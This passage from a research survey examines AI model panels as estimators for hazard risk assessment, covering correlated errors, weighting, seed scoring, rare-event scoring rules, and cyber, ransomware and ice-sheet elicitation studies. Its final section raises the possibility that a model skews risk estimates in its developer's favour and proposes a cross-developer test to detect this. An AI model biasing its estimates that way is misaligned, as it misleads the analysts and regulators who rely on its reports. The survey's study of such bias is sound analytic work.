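For the nine judges, Kohli simulated independent votes using each model's actual error rates on easy, medium and hard questions. Difficulty explained about 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent judges. A finer difficulty scale raised this share to 14%, and to as much as a third on other sets of questions. However, the difficulty ratings came from how much people disagreed about the answers, and a question that is easy for people can still be hard for models.

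Evidence that shared training text causes shared errors is mostly indirect. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) put questions about writing systems to models from four companies and found that the models' departures from the historical record correlated at 0.94 on average. The paper attributes this to the text the models learned from. The result rules out a quirk of one company's model, but similar designs and training methods across the companies could also explain it. None of these studies separated these causes, which would require training models in the same way on different text and in different ways on the same text.

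Spiro also found that, before ChatGPT was released, human forecasters on Metaculus overestimated the likelihood of events in much the same subjects as the models did, with a correlation of 0.87. The models may therefore have learned human errors from human writing. The comparison covers only five subjects, and the correlation narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. If the pattern holds up, the AI and human members of a mixed panel also share errors, so an AI system adds less to the panel than its differences from other AI systems would suggest.

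Sometimes the models misread the question in the same way. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?*, the correct answer was the effect of one variable with the others held fixed, but the models' answers leaned towards its overall association with the outcome. Removing this confusion lowered the correlations on real data but made less difference in a test with randomised data, so the confusion can't be the whole explanation. An analyst can fix this kind of error by rewording the question, which is much easier than finding a model trained on different text.

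### Human experts share errors too

Volcanologists read the same journals, attend the same conferences and often train in the same few departments. A rule that disqualified experts for sharing sources would therefore exclude most human panels as well as AI systems.

The data partly support this reply. *An investigation of dependence in expert judgement studies with multiple experts* (Wilson, 2017) examined every study then in the TU Delft database, which holds the older Classical Model panels. Correlations between different experts were more common than correlations between one expert's answers to different questions. In the studies where experts' errors were related, methods that accounted for this produced better forecasts than methods that assumed independence.

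People's errors probably overlap less than models' errors do, but no study seems to have measured both on the same hazard questions. The Classical Model database provides indirect evidence, since its equal-weight pools of experts scored acceptably even though most of their members did not. This requires the experts to have made different errors.

Kohli found that a panel of ten people was worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes, while the nine models together were worth 2.2 to 2.5. The method favours the people, because the correct answer was whatever most of the human annotators had chosen, so a mistake that most of them made didn't count as one. The panels were also artificial, since Kohli drew ten answers at random for each question from all the annotators' answers, which erases any tendency of particular people to err together.

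If the cited correlation range of 0.1 to 0.3 holds for volcanologists, 15 of them are worth between 3 and 6 independent experts, which is two to four times as many as 15 models with a correlation of 0.65. The analyst can also reduce the overlap among human experts by inviting them from different institutions and schools of thought. The evidence is mixed on whether choosing models from different companies does the same for AI systems.

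### Limiting the weight of AI systems

If each model gets one vote, averaged over its personas, a developer with six models still gets six votes. A stricter rule gives one vote to each model family, meaning all the models from one developer, but this makes the votes independent only if the families differ enough.

| Source | Correlation within families | Correlation between families |
|---|---|---|
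| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 0.34 |

Of these, only *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 combinations of models and prompts to check product labels for online shops, found a large difference. Its 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies, and Claude and Gemini were the most similar pair. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong. The researchers know of no published connection between the two models.

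Kim and colleagues also found that accuracy can matter more than a shared developer. On the smaller leaderboard, having the same developer raised a pair's agreement on wrong answers by about 2 percentage points. Agreement rose by about 13 points if both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. An analyst who picks the best model from each company may therefore end up with models that make the same errors.

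Lower correlation doesn't always mean many fewer shared mistakes, either. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, study pairs of models that judge whether claims are true. If the models wrongly accept false claims at rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the chance that both accept the same false claim is

$$p_1p_2+\rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

If two models each have an error rate of 20% and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, the chance that both are wrong is 9.8%. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this chance to 8.2%, while reducing the error rates to 15% at the original correlation lowers it to 6.8%. In tests, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation by about 0.10, but shared mistakes fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% with one method of reading the models' judgments and rose slightly with another.

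Measured differences between models may be a better guide to shared errors than company names. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared how 38 models write by compressing pairs of answers with a program similar to those that make zip files. Two answers take up less space compressed together when they have a lot of structure in common. Panels of five models chosen to differ by this measure gave about 10% fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable panels. The method needs no seed questions, which is useful where they are scarce, but the study tested it on exam questions, not hazards.

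A blunter method is to cap the total weight of all AI systems. The analyst might decide in advance to give them at most 20% together, however many there are. This requires no data and works even if every model makes the same mistake. But the number is arbitrary, and if the AI systems are better than the specialists, the cap makes the estimate worse.

### Estimating the dependence

Calculating the weights from the correlations is less arbitrary. Suppose all members are equally accurate and the humans' errors are independent of each other and of the AI systems' errors. The average is then most precise when each group's weight is proportional to its effective number. The table shows the AI systems' total weight in a panel with four people, assuming a correlation of 0.9 between personas and 0.65 between models.

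| Rule | Five personas of one model | Five models from five companies |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weight for every entry | 56% | 56% |
| One place per family | 20% | 56% |
| Cap of 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Weights from correlations | 21% | 26% |

Giving each model family one place solves the persona problem, but it does not help when models from five companies share most of their errors. Correlated errors among the people matter too. If the correlation were 0.2, the four people would count as only 2.5 independent experts, and the figures in the last row would rise to 30% and 36%.

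Merrick, van Dorp and Singh estimated the dependence between experts from their answers in a risk assessment of the Washington State ferries, and compared the result with an analysis that assumed independence. This is difficult because there are many correlations to estimate, 105 for a panel of 15, and each estimate is imprecise. If an analyst finds a correlation of 0.65 from 20 seed questions, the true value probably lies anywhere between about 0.3 and 0.85.

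More questions don't fully solve this. Kohli calculated optimal weights from the correlations on 1,000 questions per data set. On one data set, the weights closed about a fifth of the gap to independent judges, but on another they did worse than a simple majority vote. Assuming one common correlation for all AI systems is cruder but more stable. The analyst can estimate that correlation from several hundred extra questions that only the AI systems answer, although it will depend on the subject. It ranged from 0.41 to 0.83 across the three sets of puzzles in the Fortuna and Bertalanič study.

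### Admitting a model only if it helps

The analyst can also skip the correlations and test whether the pool does better on held-out seeds with the new model than without it. A mathematical identity explains why a weaker model can pass this test. For forecasts $p_1$ to $p_B$ of an event with outcome *y*, and their average $\bar p$,

$$(\bar p-y)^2=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}(p_b-y)^2-\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}(p_b-\bar p)^2$$

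The squared error of an average forecast equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their forecasts. If two models forecast 60% and 80% and the event happens, their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. The variance is 0.01, so the average forecast has a squared error of 0.09. Adding a copy of an existing member can improve the average forecast only by shifting the weights.

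Aitchison and colleagues applied a test of this kind to five models on 113 forecasting questions. They scored all 101 permitted ways of dividing five forecasts among the models, then removed each model from the best team and looked for the best replacement. Removing Grok 4 lowered the score by 1.7 points on a scale where always saying 50% scores 0 and perfect foresight scores 100. Removing GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered it by less than 0.1, because each could largely replace the other. However, they picked the best team and measured these losses on the same questions, so the real benefit is probably smaller.

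Other tests suggest that few models would pass. Fortuna and Bertalanič tried 4,928 mixtures of their models, and none was significantly better than the most accurate model alone. But mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with using each one separately, so a mixture is a reasonable choice when the analyst can't tell which model is best.

In a mixed panel, the total weight of the AI systems has to stay fixed during the test. Otherwise, a second copy of a good model could improve the pool by taking weight from weaker human experts, and the analyst would mistake this for new information. With ten or twenty seed questions, chance will also decide many of the results, especially if the analyst tries a long list of models and keeps those that seem to help. It is safer to start with one or two AI systems and require clear evidence before adding another.

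No choice of weights can remove an error that every model makes. In the puzzle study, all 15 models tended to underestimate quantities above a billion, and a weighted average of estimates that are all too low is also too low. Correcting the error takes information the models don't already share, such as a specialist's local knowledge or unpublished measurements. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* cites evidence that giving each model a different part of the available information keeps the models from following one another, which at least makes their disagreements more informative.

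## AI estimates for hazards whose true values are unknown

Nobody will ever observe the true chance that a criminal group with given skills breaks into a given company, so an analyst can't score an AI panel's estimate of it and can only look for signs that the panel is unreliable. Lorenz and Fritz require the panel to do well on similar questions with known answers and to give better estimates when it gets more relevant evidence. They count agreement with human experts and sensible written reasons as weaker support. They rule out a panel that fails either requirement, but meeting both doesn't prove that its estimates are right.

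### Similar questions with known answers

The test questions came from three public benchmarks that measure how well AI agents (language models that can run commands and use software) find and exploit security flaws. BountyBench contains 40 flaws for which companies had paid rewards, Cybench 40 hacking puzzles, and CyberGym 1,507 known vulnerabilities. Lorenz and Fritz hid one agent's success rate, showed the panel the other results with descriptions of the agents, and asked for the hidden rate. Each panel was a single model playing five roles, including a malware analyst and a compliance officer. The model answered once in each role, without discussion between roles, and the panel's estimate was the average of the five answers.

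The table shows the average error in percentage points. The last row gives the error from simply using the average of the visible results.

| Estimator | BountyBench | Cybench | CyberGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 5.7 | 4.5 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.9 | 4.0 | 5.8 |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 7.3 | 10.8 | 6.0 |
| Average of visible results | 12.3 | 20.0 | 16.7 |

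The models' accuracy doesn't seem to come from memorized results. When Lorenz and Fritz asked for the Cybench figures without showing the models any other figures, the errors rose to 18.9 points for GPT-5.1 and 13.4 for Opus. On agents whose results came out after each model's training cutoff, the panels' errors were only slightly higher than before, at 5.3 and 6.7 points.

The panels did much worse at stating their uncertainty. Each role also gave a plausible range, and between 39% and 80% of these ranges contained the true value, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz warn against reading the ranges as calibrated intervals. Even so, ranges that miss the true value more than half the time are hard to call plausible, and a risk model needs the range as well as the best guess.

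The questions were also fairly easy in that the hidden result usually lay among the visible ones, so the panel only had to place an agent between its neighbours. The panel's largest error on CyberGym was for a hidden agent that was better than every agent the panel had seen. Questions about AI hazards are often harder in this way, because analysts want to know what attackers could do with systems more capable than today's.

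### Removing the evidence

To test whether the panels used the evidence, Lorenz and Fritz repeated the exercise with the names of the agents and benchmarks hidden. With full information, the estimates correlated with the true results at 0.97 on Cybench and 0.92 on CyberGym. With only anonymous numbers, the correlations fell to −0.22 and −0.40. On BountyBench, where the panels also had to distinguish between agents on the same type of task, the correlation fell from 0.71 to 0.30.

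The negative correlations look odd, but they are what an uninformed guesser would produce. Suppose the panel has no clue and gives the average of the visible results. If *S* is the sum of all *n* results and $q_i$ is the hidden one, the estimate is

$$\hat q_i=\frac{S-q_i}{n-1}$$

Hiding a high result lowers the average of the others, so using that average to estimate each hidden result gives a correlation of exactly −1 with the true values. The panels' mildly negative correlations therefore suggest that they guessed near the middle, and the rise to above 0.9 is a real improvement.

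Nearly all of it came from the agents' names, while descriptions of the benchmarks alone made little difference. The panels mostly relied on what the models already knew about the relative abilities of, say, GPT-4o and Claude. This is legitimate expertise, and human specialists use theirs in the same way. But we can learn little from this about how well a panel would weigh unfamiliar evidence, such as a new gas reading from a volcano.

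### Malware and ice sheets

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated three human studies with AI panels, for about $180 in model fees. In one of the original studies, Malcolm Murray and colleagues asked cybersecurity experts to estimate the chance that an attacker succeeds in developing malware with a language model's help. The chance without help was 25%. The experts considered five Cybench puzzles in turn, each time assuming that the model could solve that puzzle but nothing harder.

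GPT-5.1's estimates differed from those of one human panel by an average of 5.0 percentage points, and Opus's differed by 12.8. Both AI panels were closer to that panel than a second human panel was, which differed from it by 16.6 points. But nobody knows which human panel was right, and GPT-5.1's estimates must have differed from the second panel's by an average of at least 11.6 points.

The 2019 ice-sheet study by Bamber and colleagues used the Classical Model to ask 22 specialists how much Greenland and Antarctica will add to sea level. Lorenz and Fritz had usable answers from 14 of them. They pooled the human and AI answers with equal weights, so the comparison doesn't test performance weights. For 2050 under high warming, the AI medians were about 65 mm and the human median was 120 mm. The original study's performance-weighted median was close to the equal-weight human median, so the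 choice of weights doesn't explain the gap.

GPT-5.1's median for 2300 was still about half the specialists' median. Opus's median was closer to theirs, and the two AI medians differed by a factor of 2.6. The published study may have been in both models' training data, but if the AI panels had simply repeated it, their estimates would have matched it more closely.

Lorenz and Fritz then gave GPT-5.1 some observations from after 2018. Over a few years, the ice sheets had added about 0.4 mm more to sea level than the earlier trend implied, a difference smaller than the margins of error. The panel's medians fell by 11% to 28%, and the median for 2300 under high warming fell from 1,178 to 941 mm. A lower estimate is reasonable if the panel had expected the ice loss to speed up sooner. But Lorenz and Fritz don't say whether the size of the change was right, and it's hard to see how so little data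 could justify cutting 237 mm from an estimate for 2300. A test that only checks the direction of a revision would miss this problem.

### Ransomware

The third human study was the ransomware part of the cyber risk project by Murray and colleagues. (Mario Fritz is an author of both papers, so the comparison isn't fully independent.) Nine experts estimated ten quantities for attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, at five levels of AI capability. Lorenz and Fritz's AI panels tracked the human medians well on probabilities but not on counts. These are the final medians for the most capable AI:

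| Quantity | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

Multiplying the two rows gives about 12,000 attempts a year for the human experts, 8,400 for GPT-5.1 and 158,000 for Opus. A risk model built on Opus's figures would contain 19 times as many attempts as one built on GPT-5.1's.

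The written reasons don't explain the difference between the panels' estimates. In the final round, every role in both AI panels mentioned limits such as law enforcement and a saturated market, but GPT-5.1 allowed the number of attackers to grow to about 2.7 times the baseline and Opus to about 18 times. Lorenz and Fritz had another language model label 1,862 human and AI explanations by type of reasoning. After they controlled for the panel and the question, these labels explained only about 2% of the variation in the estimates, so sensible reasons are weak evidence that an estimate is accurate.

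Changing the model also changed the estimates more than changing the persona did. In the first round, two personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points on average, while the same persona on two models differed by 4.8. After the panelists had seen a summary of each other's answers, the difference between personas shrank to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4. An analyst who looked only at the final spread within one panel would badly underestimate the uncertainty. Lorenz and Fritz recommend looking at the first-round spread and the disagreement between models instead.

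One disagreement between the human experts and the AI panels came from the wording of the question. According to the worksheet, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay $550,000 on average. The question was the average ransom across successful attacks. The human experts started from $550,000, while four of the five roles in each AI panel multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, which is arguably the more literal reading. When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question to cover only victims who pay, every role started within 6% of $550,000.

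The discussion round made the problem worse. One Opus role first read the question as intended and answered $575,000. After the summary described one estimate as notably higher than the others, the role cut its answer to $275,000. Delphi rounds are supposed to let a panelist with a good argument persuade the rest, but this role moved toward a majority that had misread the question.

Lorenz and Fritz found the ambiguity because they had human answers to compare with the AI estimates. An analyst with only an AI panel would have had to notice it in the panel's reasoning. Lorenz and Fritz could also have missed a misreading that happened to bring the AI estimates closer to the experts', because they would have had less reason to check for one.

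### How the differences multiply in a risk model

Murray and colleagues had already run their own AI panel on the ransomware questions, using five personas of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The panel's probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Its estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower than the experts'. The increase in total risk implied by the panel's estimates was sometimes less than a tenth of the increase implied by the experts'.

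The gap in total risk is so large because the model multiplies its inputs:

$$\text{annual damage}=\text{attackers}\times\text{attempts}\times P(\text{success})\times\text{damage per success}$$

Three of the four factors are quantities, and the fourth is a probability. If an AI panel agrees exactly with the experts on the probability but puts each quantity at half their value, its total is one-eighth of theirs. Close agreement on probabilities, which make up most of the questions, can therefore hide a large disagreement about the risk.

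Murray and colleagues conclude that AI estimates may be systematically too low. However, Opus's estimates of the number of attackers and attempts were far higher than those of the human experts. The direction of any error seems to depend on the model and the prompt. Nobody can yet say whether the experts or any of the AI panels are right, because no data link an AI system's benchmark score to the number of real attacks. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

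### Checks on consistency

When estimates contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, even if the true values are unknown. Before using AI panels widely, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* tested whether the estimated chance of success moved in the right direction when the attacker's skill or the target's defences changed. It also tested whether a model could predict how long human teams had needed for each Cybench puzzle, and whether help from a more capable AI system led to higher estimates.

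In the full cyber study, Sonnet 4.5 was still sometimes inconsistent, giving a lower estimate for an AI system that could solve a harder task even though, according to the prompt, that system could also solve all the easier tasks. The human experts rarely did this, but they saw all the tasks together, which makes it easier to keep estimates consistent. They made other mistakes, and one expert's estimate with AI help was a third of the baseline estimate without it, apparently because the expert had overlooked the baseline.

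A less obvious inconsistency affected the total risk. In two of the nine attack scenarios, the AI estimates implied that current AI systems reduce the damage from attacks. Part of the reason was that the panel expected AI tools to get in skilled attackers' way, but part of it was a side effect of narrow intervals. For quantities, Murray and colleagues use a distribution with the mean

$$\mu=\frac{a+4m+b}{6}$$

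where *a* is the lowest possible value, *m* the most likely and *b* the highest. Suppose the baseline damage per attack runs from $10,000 to $1 million with $100,000 most likely, so the mean is $235,000. If an AI panel then gives $80,000, $110,000 and $140,000, its best guess is 10% higher than the baseline, but the mean falls to $110,000. The panel has removed the rare, very expensive attacks without giving a reason.

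AI estimates can be consistent and stable without being accurate. Kandris, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-assisted elicitation of conditional probabilities in causal networks*, used language models to estimate how well urban greening and drainage schemes reduce the effects of heavy rain and heat. The estimates were consistent and changed little between runs, but individual probabilities still differed from the human experts'. Some of these errors spread through the rest of the network when the team tested it on difficult scenarios.

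### What agreement with experts can prove

If an AI panel agrees with human experts, it may be because both are close to the truth or because both are wrong in the same way. Suppose neither group is too high or too low on average. If their errors have standard deviations $\sigma_H$ and $\sigma_A$ and a correlation of ρ, the typical difference between their estimates is

$$\sqrt{\sigma_H^2+\sigma_A^2-2\rho\,\sigma_H\sigma_A}$$

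A difference of about 6 percentage points between two groups is consistent with independent errors of 4.5 points each, but it is equally consistent with errors of 20 points each that have a correlation of 0.95. A bias that both groups share doesn't affect the difference.

Models learn from what experts write, so they could realistically share experts' errors. Models and experts may also agree because they received the same starting point. In the malware study, everyone knew that the chance without AI was 25%, and all the panels gave between 27% and 34% for the easiest puzzle. Agreement generally weakened farther from such baselines, where an analyst needs the estimates most.

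Disagreement between estimates proves more than agreement does, because it sets a minimum on the error. If two estimates of a positive quantity differ by a factor of *k*, at least one of them is wrong by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$ or more. GPT-5.1 and Opus differed by a factor of 6.5 on the number of attackers, so at least one was off by a factor of at least 2.5. For the ice sheets in 2050, either the AI or the human median is off by a factor of about 1.36 or more.

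If an AI panel's estimates have matched those of human panels in several similar studies, an analyst can use it to predict what a new human panel would say, and reserve the specialists for questions where the models' estimates differ. The AI panel would then be a less expensive substitute for expert opinion, but it would reproduce any errors in that opinion.

### Whether seed scores carry over

The cyber results show that seed scores can be of little help with the target questions. GPT-5.1 and Opus both had an average error of 5.3 points across the three benchmarks. An analyst who used the benchmarks as seed questions would weight the two models about equally, and would not learn which model's estimate of the number of attackers to believe.

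The best human evidence comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts gave probabilities in 2022 for events in the next few years and for catastrophes by 2100, such as deadly pandemics and nuclear wars. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares participants' estimates of the long-run risks with their accuracy on the first 38 questions that resolved. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

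This result shows only that accurate forecasters didn't give consistently higher or lower estimates than the others. Nobody knows which estimates were closest to the truth, so accurate forecasters may still be better at judging long-run risks. If the pattern held for a hazard panel, weighting by seed scores wouldn't consistently raise or lower the pooled estimate. Cooke's weights could still change it a lot, because they often give all the weight to one or two people, whose views on the hazard would be almost a random draw from the panel.

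The test may also have missed a real relationship, since 38 questions measure skill imprecisely. If a share *R* of the variation in accuracy scores reflects lasting skill and the rest is luck, a true correlation *r* will appear as

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r\sqrt{R}$$

When *R* is 0.25, a true correlation of 0.3 would appear as 0.15. In a sample of 169 people, chance alone often produces correlations nearly that large.

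On the short-run questions, individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. The questions are also weak seeds for this reason, since weights based on them favour people who expect little to happen. That expectation may be right in most years, but risk analysts mainly want to know about the years when it is wrong.

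Overall scores also hid a difference between subjects. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more so. On four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average chance of 9.7% to what happened, compared with 24.6% for experts. One of these outcomes was a gold-medal performance by AI at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. For a hazard that depends on AI progress, seeds about AI would have given the experts more weight than seeds about other subjects.

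### When the event is rare

Many hazards are so rare that even a well-chosen set of seeds cannot separate good estimates from bad ones. If the true chance is 1 in 1,000, even an estimate ten times too high raises the expected penalty very little. The table shows the expected penalties for this and other wrong estimates, along with the penalty for the right one.

| Estimate when the truth is 1 in 1,000 | Extra Brier penalty | Extra logarithmic penalty |
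|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.000081 | 0.0067 |
| 1 in 400 | 0.0000023 | 0.0006 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0000008 | 0.0014 |
| Zero | 0.000001 | infinite |

If an event's true chance is 1 in 1,000, a panel that calls it impossible gets a better Brier score, on average, than one that says 1 in 400. *The problem with the Brier score* (Jewson, 2018) uses such a case to argue that forecasters should abandon the score and use the probability they gave to the actual outcomes, which amounts to the logarithmic score. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) shows that for any event with a true chance below 50%, an estimate of zero gets a better average Brier score than any estimate more than twice the true chance. The paper uses 1 in 1,000 as the true chance because it was close to the estimated chance of a strong earthquake near L'Aquila, Italy,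 in the days before one struck the city in 2009.

The logarithmic score is better here, but it still penalises an estimate that is ten times too high about five times as much as one that is ten times too low. A safety regulator would probably want the opposite. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a family of alternatives called Shifted-Power Bregman loss. These can penalise underestimates more than overestimates, and they give a finite score to an estimate of zero. They were designed for estimating how often a language model produces a rare output, but an analyst could also use them on simulated hazards, where many runs reveal the true probability.

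Until at least one of the events happens, no scoring rule helps, because a panel that always gives a probability of zero has the best possible score, even with the logarithmic rule. The next table shows the chance that no events happen in a set of independent seeds.

| True chance of each event | 20 seeds | 100 seeds | 1,000 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 82% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 90% | 37% |
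| 1 in 10,000 | 99.8% | 99% | 90% |

With 20 seed events, usually none will occur, whether each has a 1-in-100 or a 1-in-10,000 chance. Serafini and colleagues recommend calculating a confidence interval for the difference between two forecasters' scores and declaring no preference if the interval includes zero. For rare hazards, an analyst who followed this advice would seldom have grounds to weight the forecasters unequally.

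One way around the problem is to divide the rare event into more common steps, as Murray and colleagues do for cyber attacks. The chance that an attack succeeds is the product of the chances that each step succeeds, given success in the steps before it. A 1-in-1,000 event might consist of three steps with a 10% chance each, and a few hundred seeds can show whether a panel is well calibrated at around 10%. But errors compound across steps, and a single AI panel is likely to have the same bias at every step. If each of ten estimates is 10% too high, the final probability is 2.6 times too high.

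Another approach is to score the parts of a forecast that can be checked. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* asked 46 specialists and 22 general forecasters about human-caused epidemics. The median specialist put the annual chance of one that kills 100,000 people at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if language models gained certain abilities. Ten years without such an epidemic would do little to show which figure is right, since the chance of that is 97% at 0.3% a year and 86% at 1.5%. The forecasts of when models would gain those abilities were easier to check. The participants didn't expect the abilities before 2030, but *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* reports that AI systems already had some of them.

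### Who has an interest in the answer

Estimates of the danger from AI can affect the companies that make it. A low estimate may help a developer avoid restrictions, while a high one may make its products look impressive or support rules that hurt its competitors. A language model's developer chooses the training text and decides which answers to reward, so the developer's interests could influence the model's estimates even if nobody intended it.

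In their cyber study, Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to estimate how much current AI helps attackers, and they set the level of current AI partly by Sonnet 4.5's own score on Cybench. The model was in effect estimating the danger of systems like itself, and its estimates of the increase in risk were lower than the human experts'. The lower estimates are consistent with a bias in its developer's favour, but ordinary differences between models explain them at least as well, since Opus 4.1, from the same company, predicted far more attacks than the experts did.

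An analyst could test for such a bias by asking models from two developers, A and B, about both companies' products. If $\hat q_{XY}$ is the risk that X's model assigns to Y's product, the combined bias in favour of their own products is

$$(\hat q_{AB}-\hat q_{AA})+(\hat q_{BA}-\hat q_{BB})$$

Suppose A's model gives a 10% risk for A's product and 14% for B's, while B's model gives 15% for A's and 13% for B's. Each model rates the other developer's product as riskier, by 4 and 2 percentage points, so the result is 6 points. If one model gives lower estimates for everything, or one product really is more dangerous, that difference cancels out. The test can't detect a bias that makes every developer's model underestimate or overestimate AI risk in general.

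Lorenz and Fritz's benchmark questions would allow a similar check against known answers, because the hidden results came from agents built on several companies' models. They don't report whether GPT-5.1 overestimated OpenAI's agents. They do mention a related risk of bias from using a newer GPT model to label GPT-5.1's written explanations, and they consider that bias small but not zero.

Human experts on AI have interests too. In *Tetlock on low AI xrisk*, an online discussion of the tournament, one commenter argued that people who work on AI safety gain money and status by exaggerating the danger, and that people who overestimate it are more likely to enter the field. Another replied that the tournament had recruited experts on AI in general, not safety workers, but later became less sure of this. Employees of AI companies who own shares may have an incentive to understate the danger.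 Self-selection is a harder problem than these incentives, because it involves no dishonesty and a declaration of interests won't reveal it.

Seed questions are poorly suited to catching either kind of bias. An expert with a stake in the answer can answer questions about last year's security incidents honestly and accurately but still skew the one estimate that matters. A high score would then give the biased estimate more weight. When the experts are people, the analyst can invite specialists with opposing interests and publish their estimates separately. A simpler precaution for AI systems is not to ask a developer's model about that developer's products. This may reduce accuracy only slightly, since Kimi K2.5, from a Chinese company, did about as well on the benchmark questions as the models from OpenAI and Anthropic.
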